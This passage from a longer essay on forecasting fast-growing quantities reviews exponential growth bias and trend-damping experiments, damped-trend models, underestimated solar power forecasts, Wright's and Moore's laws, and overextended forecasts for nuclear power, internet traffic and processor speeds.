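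A narrower reference class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, so a forecaster can't simply pick the narrowest. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that when many predictions are made at once, statistical tools can reduce this difficulty across the whole set, although they can't solve it for any single prediction. A tournament with hundreds of questions is a little like this, since a forecaster who keeps choosing poor classes will see it in her scores. Someone asked about one unprecedented technology a decade ahead doesn't get that feedback.

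Even a well-chosen reference class can go out of date. Augenblick and Rabin also examined Fangraphs, a baseball website that estimates each team's chance of winning from how often teams in similar situations won over the previous ten years or so. Across 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little. One explanation they suggest is that the link between a situation and its result may have changed in that time. The error was small, as one would expect in a game whose rules barely change. Past cases go out of date much faster for technologies that double every few months.

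Counting past occurrences can also look more rigorous than it is. Sanders, a domain expert on the sceptical side of a debate about existential risk from AI, presents the historical precedent as a list of things that have never happened, including the development of artificial general intelligence. This argument has some force for human extinction, because there is no series of smaller cases with a growth rate to measure. It has much less force for a benchmark score or a number of chips, where the forecaster can measure past growth as well as count past occurrences.

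Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Larsen, thinks the term "outside view" has become part of the problem. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) says that the term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but that he had heard people use it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, correction for bias and the feeling that something sounds too strange to be true. He objects that these methods benefit from the good reputation that reference classes earned in research. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead.

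One reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up the term "outside view", and that people should say what they mean by it. Kokotajlo agreed that this milder proposal was sensible but kept his own. Another reader found it useful to have one label for reasoning from patterns and another for reasoning from mechanisms. By that definition, a forecaster who counts dramatic events and a critic who extends a growth curve are both taking the outside view, so neither can settle the argument by appealing to it.

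### When the growth slows

So far the quantity has kept doubling because the example assumed it would. Suppose instead that it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling K of 170, and with r and m defined as before. Dividing the exponential that it resembles early on, K·e^(r(t − m)), by the curve itself gives

1 + e^(r(t − m)) = 1 / (1 − x/K)

where x is the true value. A forecaster who extends the early exponential is therefore about 11% too high when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling. She is exactly twice too high at the midpoint, where t = m, and ten times too high at nine tenths.

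With a ceiling of 170 and the same initial speed, the quantity reaches 85, half the ceiling, at month 24. A forecaster who extends today's 10 by four doublings predicts 160, which is 1.9 times too high, while a no-change forecast is 8.5 times too low. At month 48 the quantity is 160. The no-change forecast of 10 is 16 times too low, and the exponential forecast of 2,560 is 16 times too high. After that, the exponential forecast is further off, and its error keeps doubling while the no-change forecast's error barely grows.

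A lower ceiling would make the trend-follower the worse forecaster much sooner. With a ceiling of 20, the quantity would reach only about 19 at month 24, so the forecast of 160 would be about 8.5 times the actual value. But growth would already have slowed to 50% over the last half-year instead of 100%, and anyone who measured the growth rate would have seen it. This warning depends on a gradual slowdown, and a law, a budget or the top of a percentage scale can stop growth with much less notice.

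Measuring the growth rate again at each step reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With the ceiling at 170, a forecaster who always extends the latest half-year's percentage growth to month 24 successively forecasts 142, 127, 110 and 94, and the outcome is 85. She revises downward every time, as predictably as the no-change forecaster revises upward. She could avoid some of this by assuming a lower growth rate for each further step ahead, as damped trends do. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, counts a robust method for damping percentage growth as the most important practical advance since his previous review, 20 years earlier.

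## Experiments on how people extend a rising series

The arithmetic of lag matters only if people allow for too little growth. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by showing people a rising series and asking what comes next. Most answers are too low, but researchers disagree about how much of the shortfall is a mistake.

### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a yearly series that followed the curve eˣ, so each value was about 2.7 times the one before. They asked for the value in the tenth year, which would be about 22,000 at the same rate. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Researchers now call this tendency exponential growth bias.

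The study is still a standard citation, although Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed". One problem is that the question sounds like a request for a forecast but was marked as arithmetic, so a participant who expected the growth to slow down would have been marked wrong. But other researchers have found the same underestimation with other tasks.

Researchers describe the error in two ways. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, write that people extend a series at a constant percentage rate, but with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one. By that account, someone would treat a quantity that doubles every six months as doubling every two and a half years or more. If the quantity started at 10, they would forecast about 17 for month 24 instead of 160.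 Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, instead define the bias as a tendency to treat exponential growth as linear.

Stango and Zinman used American household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Interviewers asked how much it would cost in total to repay a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. If a respondent said $1,200, the extra $200 looks like 20% interest, but the true annual rate is about 35% because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. The question therefore tests more than compounding. Households that underestimated the rate by more also borrowed more, saved less and benefited more from financial advice, even after the researchers controlled for many other differences between households. This correlation does not show that the bias caused the borrowing.

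Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, worked out how someone who partly neglects compounding would revise her spending plans. A saver keeps finding more money than she expected and raises her planned spending, while a borrower keeps finding more debt and cuts hers. Each keeps revising in one direction, as a forecaster would if she never updated her estimate of growth.

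### Covid-19 cases and what reduced the error

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the five days up to 21 March. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Because these days had already passed, the participants cannot have been allowing for a future slowdown, though they may have misremembered the earlier figures.

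In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that people forget how the spread speeds up, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the true curve than those of people who had not read it, but the warning removed only part of the error. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half estimated in three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who made a single estimate.

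A higher estimate extended the series more accurately but did not necessarily predict the number of recorded cases better. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March. Doubling every three days would have brought that to 6.4 million by 15 April, but the official count was still well under a million because much of the country was staying at home.

Earlier attempts to reduce the bias had mostly failed. Wagenaar and Timmers found that neither more data points nor working year by year helped. The steps may have worked in the Covid-19 study because each one covered one doubling, so participants didn't have to estimate the growth rate first. That explanation fits the idea that people mainly misjudge the rate.

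Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested the same idea by telling one group the daily growth rate of an epidemic and another group its doubling time, with about 110 people in each. The correct answers correspond to 30 days of growth from just under 1,000 cases.

| Speed of growth | Median answer, given the rate | Median answer, given the doubling time | Correct answer |
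|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Presenting growth as a doubling time instead of a rate removes most of the error, but not all of it when growth is fast. For the fast epidemic, the median answer was about 67 times too low when people saw the rate and about four times too low when they saw the doubling time. Two thirds of the doubling-time group still underestimated.

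People also make much smaller errors when the series is inverted so that it decreases, as Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. About a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the correct answer.

Experiments give mixed results on whether people forecast better with a logarithmic axis, which shows steady percentage growth as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, participants greatly underestimated growth on ordinary axes but forecast close to the target on logarithmic ones. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential curves. A logarithmic axis, cleaner data and more mathematical knowledge all reduced the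 error. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people who saw a logarithmic axis overestimated growth, and many misread the marks on the axis.

### Trend damping

Forecasting researchers found a milder version of the pattern on ordinary charts. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) gave 350 MBA students 18 series and compared their forecasts with straight lines a computer fitted to the same data. The students' forecasts fell below upward trend lines and above downward ones, a tendency called trend damping.

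In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) give three possible explanations for why people's forecasts fall short of a trend. People might start from the latest value and adjust too little for the trend. They might move their forecasts towards the average of the trends they had seen in the same experiment. Or they might have learned from experience that most trends fade, and forecast accordingly.

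In their first experiment, 662 web volunteers each saw 20 charts of a company's sales over 50 periods and clicked where they expected the next eight points to fall. Their forecasts were too low on most of the steeper curves. They were too high on curves that were already flattening, which the researchers call anti-damping. Adjusting too little from the latest value cannot alone explain this result, because it would make forecasts too low on every rising curve.

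The second experiment used straight lines and a paid panel, with bonuses for accuracy. The shallowest line rose by 0.6 pixels per period and the steepest by 6.2. When the data contained little noise, the average forecast slopes for these lines were 0.89 and 5.42. With more noise they were 1.20 and 4.89, so people relied more on their expectations when the evidence was poorer. Forecasts also depended on the other lines people saw. For a noisy line with a slope of 3.8, people forecast a slope of 3.15 if their other lines were shallower and 3.90 if the others were steeper.

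To remove the influence of other charts, Harvey and Reimers then gave 1,265 people one series each. Participants still damped straight and accelerating trends, so the mixture of charts can't be the only cause of damping. They also showed anti-damping on the flattening curve, but only when the researchers excluded the most extreme answers. The mixture of charts may still explain the anti-damping, which was clearest in the experiments where people saw more than one chart.

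Harvey and Reimers favour the third explanation, that people have adapted to a world in which growth usually runs out of resources. They cite a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, who asked Canadians and Israelis to forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. Both groups forecast too low, but the Israelis, who had lived through faster inflation, underestimated prices by much less.

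Not everyone accepts this explanation. In *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, Tsaneva-Atanasova, Kusev and colleagues (2018) still model damping as the result of people adjusting too little from the average of recent values.

These experiments cannot show whether damping is a mistake, because the experimenters' series always continued on the same curve. Anyone who expected a trend to fade was therefore bound to be less accurate. Whether that expectation is sensible depends on how real trends behave.

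### The damped-trend model and its competition record

Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published a statistical model in 1985 that builds in the same expectation. It starts from Holt's method, in which the level ℓ and the growth estimate b give a forecast of ℓ + hb for h periods ahead. Gardner and McKenzie shrink the growth by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, at every step:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ

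The updating rules change in the same way. If e is again the error of the last forecast,

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = φbₜ₋₁ + αβeₜ

Setting φ to 1 gives Holt's method, and setting it to 0 gives a flat forecast at the current level. For any φ below 1, the forecasts level off at ℓ + bφ/(1 − φ). For example, suppose sales are 100 and rising by 10 a month, with φ = 0.9. The forecasts for the next four months are 109, 117, 124 and 131, and later forecasts never go above 190. Holt's method gives 110, 120, 130 and 140 for the same four months.

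On logarithms, φ shrinks the percentage growth. For the earlier quantity that stands at 10 and has doubled every six months, the forecasts are:

| φ | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 48 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full trend) | 20 | 40 | 160 | 2,560 | none |
| 0.9 | 19 | 33 | 85 | 349 | 5,120 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 27 | 51 | 100 | 160 |
| 0 (no change) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

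A small difference in φ makes a large difference to the forecast after a few years. Choosing φ amounts to guessing how many doublings remain, which is nine if φ is 0.9 and four if it is 0.8.

The evidence for damping comes from the M competitions, organised by Spyros Makridakis, in which researchers test forecasting methods on large collections of real series. Harvey and Reimers report that Gardner and McKenzie compared damped and undamped trends on the 1,001 series of the first competition and found that damping improved forecasts at longer horizons. The same comparison on the 3,003 series of the third competition, published in 2000, confirmed the result. Researchers who built rule-based forecasting systems also found that damping rules made the systems more accurate.

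This is the best general argument for the cautious habit, because it draws on thousands of series and does not depend on anyone's judgment about a particular case. It also provides a base rate for growth, since trends in a sample of real data tend to weaken afterwards.

But the argument only supports reducing the growth rate in a forecast, and it doesn't justify ignoring growth. The damped forecasts beat a straight extension of the trend, and they still include most of the near-term growth. In the table, a forecaster who uses φ = 0.9 predicts 85 for month 24, more than eight times the no-change forecast.

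Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that forecasters should damp more when a series is noisy or its trend erratic. By the same reasoning, forecasters should damp less than average when a quantity has doubled regularly for many years. The competitions mostly used business, economic and demographic data, so they provide little evidence about quantities that double every few months.

### From volunteers to superforecasters

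The people in these experiments were students, web volunteers and paid panel members, not superforecasters. But skill may not be enough to remove the bias. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which it persisted among people with mathematical training or experience of growth processes, and among people who were paid for accuracy.

A tournament forecaster can also use a spreadsheet. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) separates arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual ones, which it can't. Participants greatly overestimated their own accuracy, so people who need a calculator may not use one. Superforecasters probably make few arithmetic errors, but a calculator can't correct damping, because damping expresses a belief about how long growth lasts.

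The experiments also did not use data from fast-growing technologies. Harvey and Reimers labelled their charts as sales, profits or losses, and even their steepest curve rose by only about a third over the eight periods that people had to forecast. Participants knew nothing else about the company, whereas someone forecasting a technology can look at investment, costs and the reasons for past growth.

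The finding most relevant to the dispute is that people who had mostly seen charts with shallow trends forecast less growth for a steeper one. If this also happens outside the laboratory, years of questions on elections and border disputes, most of which end with the status quo intact, could lead a forecaster to expect too little growth from a technology.

Harvey and Reimers proposed an experiment to test whether such expectations carry over from one subject to another. One group would practise on steep series and another on shallow ones, and then everyone would forecast the same medium trend. Half of each group would practise and be tested on the same subject, and the other half on different subjects. If practice affected forecasts as strongly across subjects as within one, that would support the claim that success in political tournaments encourages low forecasts for technology.

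## Solar power: costs and installations that outran the forecasts

Solar power is a real quantity, unlike the charts in those experiments. It climbed steeply for decades, and professional forecasters published new projections every year. The best known come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974 by a group of mostly wealthy countries, which publishes the *World Energy Outlook* annually.

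Auke Hoekstra, an adviser on electric mobility at Eindhoven University of Technology, plots each edition's projection of yearly solar installations against the installations that followed. Koomey describes the pattern in what was then the agency's central scenario in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. The agency expected yearly installations to stay at their current level, then in the next edition raised the starting point to match the new data and again projected no growth.

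This chart shows the capacity added each year, so a flat line means that total capacity keeps rising by the same number of gigawatts (GW) annually. The agency made much the same forecast as the forecaster who added the last half-year's gain each time and predicted 30 when the outcome was 160.

The table compares projections from five editions with what happened. Energy Bulletin, an energy news site, reports the projection from 2000. The solar trade magazine pv magazine reports those from 2015 and 2018 in *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The climate news site Carbon Brief reports the last two in Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024) and *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (2025).

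| Edition | Projection for solar power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | The total passed 18 GW in 2009 and 700 GW in 2020 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions below the 2013 level (about 38 GW) until at least 2035 | About 100 GW added in 2017 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions declining to 90 GW by 2035 | More than 400 GW added in 2024 |
| 2024 | Generation four times as high by 2030 | Not yet known |
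| 2025 | Growth of 344% by 2035 | Not yet known |

Much of the criticism of the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts comes from people with a stake in solar power, but a journal study of every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 supports it. According to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), even the agency's most ambitious scenarios projected far too little solar, although its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

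Growth was also foreseeable at the time. Bloomberg New Energy Finance projected in 2015 that additions would keep growing, as did Greenpeace with two industry bodies, according to the pv magazine article on the 2015 edition.

The agency's 2025 projection is much higher, but it is still roughly what would happen if annual additions stopped growing almost at once. If the 344% increase counts from 2024, solar generation would grow by an average of 31% of its 2024 level each year. If it kept doubling about every three years, as it has recently, it would add 26% of that level in the first year and 33% in the second.

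A forecast that solar growth will slow is easier to defend now than it was in 2015. Solar power supplied about 1% of the world's electricity that year and about 7% in 2024. If its output doubled every three years until 2035, it would grow nearly 13-fold, to almost 90% of all the electricity generated in 2024. Demand will grow too, but solar now has much less room to keep doubling. Forecasters can estimate when the slowdown will come by fitting a logistic or similar S-shaped curve, but *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of doing so and develops a method that also uses evidence on how earlier technologies spread.

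### The agency's reply

The agency says that none of its scenarios "is a forecast" (*In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, 2025). Its Stated Policies Scenario, which replaced the one on Hoekstra's chart, is based on measures that governments have already put in place and specific ones under development (*World Energy Outlook 2021 shows a new energy economy is emerging*, 2021).

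This is a fair reply to some of the criticism. A projection that assumes current policies isn't wrong merely because governments later change them, and many governments did introduce solar subsidies and targets that they had not announced in 2000.

But it doesn't explain why scenarios that assumed much stronger policies were also too low, or why the line stayed flat when each new edition could take account of the policies adopted since the last. The agency also invites people to rely on its numbers. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the agency's description of the outlook as "the world’s most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections".

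The agency also publishes projections that it calls forecasts, and it has repeatedly raised them. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency's 2021 forecast for renewable additions was nearly 40% higher than its forecast from a year earlier. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that the 2022 forecast was 76% higher than the one from two years earlier. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the pandemic did less damage than the agency had expected in 2020, and the war in Ukraine gave governments new reasons to build renewables in 2022. But the agency had been raising its expectations for a decade, which is the kind of pattern that Nordhaus's test is meant to detect.

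Holding policy fixed also assumes the status quo, even if it sounds neutral. As solar power gets cheaper, supporting it costs governments less, so their policies are likely to change as the technology grows.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Forecasters who wanted to predict solar costs had two simple formulas available. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls as a power of the total amount ever made:

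c = c₀ · (x/x₀)^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and w measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate:

L = 1 − 2^(−w)

The other formula generalises Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general version, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

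c = c₀ · e^(−μt)

Solar modules, the panels themselves, have a learning rate of about 20%, which makes w about 0.32. Suppose they cost $1.00 a watt when the world has made 100 GW of them. Under Wright's law they will cost 80 cents at 200 GW, 64 cents at 400 GW and 51 cents at 800 GW. If cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 10.6% a year.

The two formulas therefore give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, with μ = w·g. They differ when that growth rate changes. Suppose a forecaster expects the world to make 40 GW of modules every year. Cumulative production then takes two and a half years to go from 100 to 200 GW, another five to reach 400 GW and another ten to reach 800 GW. After the first ten years it is 500 GW and modules cost 60 cents. If cumulative production instead doubled every two years, it would be 3,200 GW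 by then and modules would cost 33 cents.

A forecaster who uses Wright's law and holds installations flat will also expect costs to fall slowly. The higher expected costs then seem to confirm that installations will stay low, so the two underestimates can reinforce each other.

The formulas also suggest different causes. People often take Wright's law to mean that costs fall because manufacturers learn by making things, whereas under Moore's law costs fall over time regardless of how much is produced. Data from a steadily growing industry can't easily show which explanation is right. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a 2014 paper by Nordhaus on the statistical problem of separating learning from technical progress that would have happened anyway.

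### Testing the laws on past technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They used a method called hindcasting. For every possible past date, they fitted each formula to the data available by then, forecast later costs and measured the errors.

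Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined them fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

The researchers also forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems, using data from 1977 to 2009. Solar costs had recently risen, partly because of a shortage of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels. The researchers extended the long-run trend anyway. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. By the end of 2010, module prices had almost returned to the old learning curve.

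Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecaster should trust a trend of this kind. Let y be the logarithm of the cost. In their model it changes each year by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. She then starts from today's cost and adds that estimate, μ̂, for each of the next τ years. Her error is

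error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the variance of this error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term grows because shocks accumulate, and the second grows because any error in the slope matters more the further she extends the trend. A longer record reduces only the second term.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implied, but the squared errors were on average about twice as large as predicted. Because good years tended to follow good years, they allowed for correlation between successive shocks and widened the error bars. With this correction, the predicted distribution of errors matched the real one.

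Their method applies the habits of good tournament forecasters to growth rates. It starts from the latest value and bases its uncertainty partly on a reference class of other technologies. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the data were sparse. This is consistent with damping the forecasts, but only by a small amount.

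Solar modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. The method gives a central forecast of about 15 cents in 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, which is well within the 2030 range but already below the central forecast.

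Wright's law would not have been much of an independent check. A 2017 follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues used methods of this kind to compare three futures for the world's energy system. They concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. The savings depend on building the plants, because under Wright's law costs fall only as more is produced.

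They also report that earlier energy models projected solar costs would fall by an average of 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that difference makes the projected cost nearly four times the actual cost. *Clean technology cost projections*, a data paper from October 2025, cites recent studies that still find many projections for solar power and batteries too pessimistic.

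### Expert estimates against fitted trends

Another way to forecast costs is to ask specialists. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with statistical models. They used 25 sets of expert elicitations made between 2007 and 2016, in which specialists had given probability ranges for future costs. They then produced forecasts from the same past dates with four models, some based on Wright's law and some on Moore's, and compared both kinds of forecast with observed costs in 2019. They had both kinds for six energy technologies.

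The models did better than the experts. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the outcome nine times in ten, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre whose researchers took part, reports that the models' central forecasts were also closer to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. In forecasts for 2030, the experts gave narrower ranges than the models, a sign of overconfidence.

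But for five of the six technologies, the central forecasts from both approaches were higher than the actual cost. Even a forecaster who assumed that past rates of improvement would continue was too pessimistic.

Six technologies is a small sample. If the forecasts had been unbiased and the technologies independent, five or more would have come in below the central forecast about 11% of the time. The technologies were not independent. Meng and colleagues attribute the errors to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policies and social and market forces. According to CMCC, the study covered at most ten years of forecasts, and the researchers do not claim that models beat experts in general. Experts may be the only source for a new technology without a cost record.

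Wind power shows the size of the errors more clearly. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed wind experts in 2015 and later compared their answers with actual costs. The lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that costs fell below even the low-cost case, to which the experts had given a 10% chance. Over five years, the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35% to 46%, two to four times its long-term average, so extending the old trend would also have underestimated the fall in costs.

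The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested a social reason for cautious forecasts. He told Quartz that an expert who predicts an 80% fall in cost over ten years risks being "laughed out of the room". Solar power's 15% annual fall in cost amounts to 80% over ten years.

### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Most technologies haven't followed solar power's path. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include six of the ten energy technologies in their data: Brazilian ethanol, gas-fired power plants, onshore gas pipelines, petrol, crude oil and nuclear power. Of the 53 they kept, solar was among the faster improvers. Costs fell by roughly 10% a year or less for 47 of them and by at least 30% a year for five, which were four kinds of electronic hardware and DNA sequencing.

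Coal has cost roughly the same, after inflation, for 150 years, though its price has varied by a factor of three. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled over several decades while the industry gained experience building plants. Under Wright's law, that experience should have lowered the cost.

Forecasters are not always too cautious. They expected nuclear power to be cheap, for example, but Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of US nuclear costs were about three times too low for several decades. Official projections of nuclear capacity were also far too high. In a review of cost forecasting, Gambhir (2021) likewise finds that forecasters overestimated cost reductions for nuclear power and underestimated them for offshore wind. Way and colleagues note that solar power has been growing much as nuclear power did in the 1970s, but with falling costs.

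The nuclear case is also a reason for caution about the successful hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies using the full cost record, which nobody has when a technology is young. Someone who extrapolates an early fall in costs may have picked a technology that would later be excluded, as 13 were. In the Nagy data, annual production rarely fell much, so the set probably contains few technologies that failed. The error bars are a good guide for a technology already known to be improving steadily, but they understate the risk for a newer one.

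Forecasters might reduce that risk by looking at how the technology is made. Fuel prices strongly affect the cost of electricity from fossil fuels, as Our World in Data explains, whereas sunlight is free and most of the cost of solar power is equipment. Factories make solar modules in huge numbers, while builders assemble each nuclear plant on site. The models that Meng and colleagues used gave lower 2030 costs for more modular technologies, which are made of many small identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones.

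A 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, they asked experts to rate how complex each component was to design and how much customisation it needed, rather than to predict costs, which experts had done poorly. They then used the ratings to estimate a learning rate from the records of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. All three technologies got cheaper, so this check does not show whether the method would have identified nuclear power as an exception in advance.

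## Forecasts that extended growth too far

In the 1970s, official bodies forecast far too much nuclear power, whereas the International Energy Agency later forecast too little solar. Forecasters also expected too much growth in internet traffic in the 1990s and in processor speeds in the early 2000s. In each case, growth had been fast for years, and people with good access to information expected it to continue. Nuclear capacity and processor speeds stalled, for different reasons, while internet traffic kept growing, though much more slowly than people claimed.

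### Nuclear power

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry, projected that the United States would have about 1,200 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. The country actually had about 98 GW that year, and its capacity from all sources was about 810 GW, less than the Commission had forecast for nuclear alone. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency projected about 4,450 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide in 2000, nearly 13 times the actual figure of about 350 GW.

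The American projection relied on two trends. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year since the Second World War, and utilities were ordering more and more reactors, up to a record 41 in 1973. Then oil prices jumped and growth in electricity use slowed. At 7% a year, electricity use would have reached 6.6 times its 1972 level by 2000, but it only slightly more than doubled. If the Commission assumed something close to 7%, slower growth in demand explains a factor of about three in its twelvefold overshoot, and the remaining factor of four comes from nuclear power supplying a much smaller share of electricity than expected.

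That share was small mainly because of cost. Reactors took longer to build and cost more than utilities had planned, at a time of high interest rates, and utilities cancelled more than 100 of them. Orders had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so public alarm cannot be the main explanation in the United States, although stricter safety rules added to the cost. Politics mattered more in other countries. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a finished reactor, while the French government kept building until nuclear plants supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity.

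The International Atomic Energy Agency had assumed that growth in nuclear capacity would slow. World capacity grew from about 16 GW in 1970 to about 60 GW in 1974, doubling roughly every two years, and the agency's projection for 2000 implied a doubling every 4.2 years, about half that rate. The projection was still far too high because capacity almost stopped growing after 1990.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, quotes an earlier forecast that came closer. The forecast, from 1967, was that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from a planned 3.7 GW in 1970 to 370 GW in 2000. The 3.7 GW figure is much too small to cover all the Community's power stations, so it almost certainly refers to nuclear plants. In 2000 the six countries that made up the Community in 1967 had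 about 90 GW of nuclear capacity, a quarter of the forecast.

### Internet traffic

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at the telecoms company WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, made similar claims. At that rate traffic would grow about 12.5-fold every year.

Coffman and Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked the claim the same year against data on network capacity and use. They found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. In 1995 and 1996, when the web was new to most people, traffic had grown at about the rate in the slogan, and people kept repeating the slogan after growth slowed.

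According to later estimates, American long-distance networks carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 and between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000, or 13 to 23 times as much. Had traffic doubled every 100 days, it would have grown 25,000-fold over those four years, so a 1996 forecast based on that rate would have been at least 1,000 times too high for 2000.

Telecoms companies raised money and laid optical fibre as if the faster growth were real. New equipment also let each fibre carry more data, which made the surplus worse, and in the early 2000s most of the new fibre lay unused. WorldCom, whose managers had also falsified its accounts, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. It was the largest American company to have done so at the time.

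Traffic kept roughly doubling every year into the early 2000s, so a forecaster who extended the measured trend would have been about right. This makes the case a weak argument against extending trends, but a better one for checking the data and distrusting a growth rate based on only two years.

### Processor speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through each second. Intel's fastest chips went from about 33 megahertz (MHz) in 1990 to 1 gigahertz (GHz), or 1,000 MHz, in 2000, so speeds doubled every two years. The 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, which chip companies drew up together, projected about 11.5 GHz for 2010, and Intel staff also talked publicly of 10 GHz chips. In late 2004 Intel reached 3.8 GHz and cancelled a planned 4 GHz model. Ordinary desktop chips in 2010 still ran at 3 to 4 GHz, about a third of the projection.

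The limit was heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is approximately

P = a · N · C · V² · f

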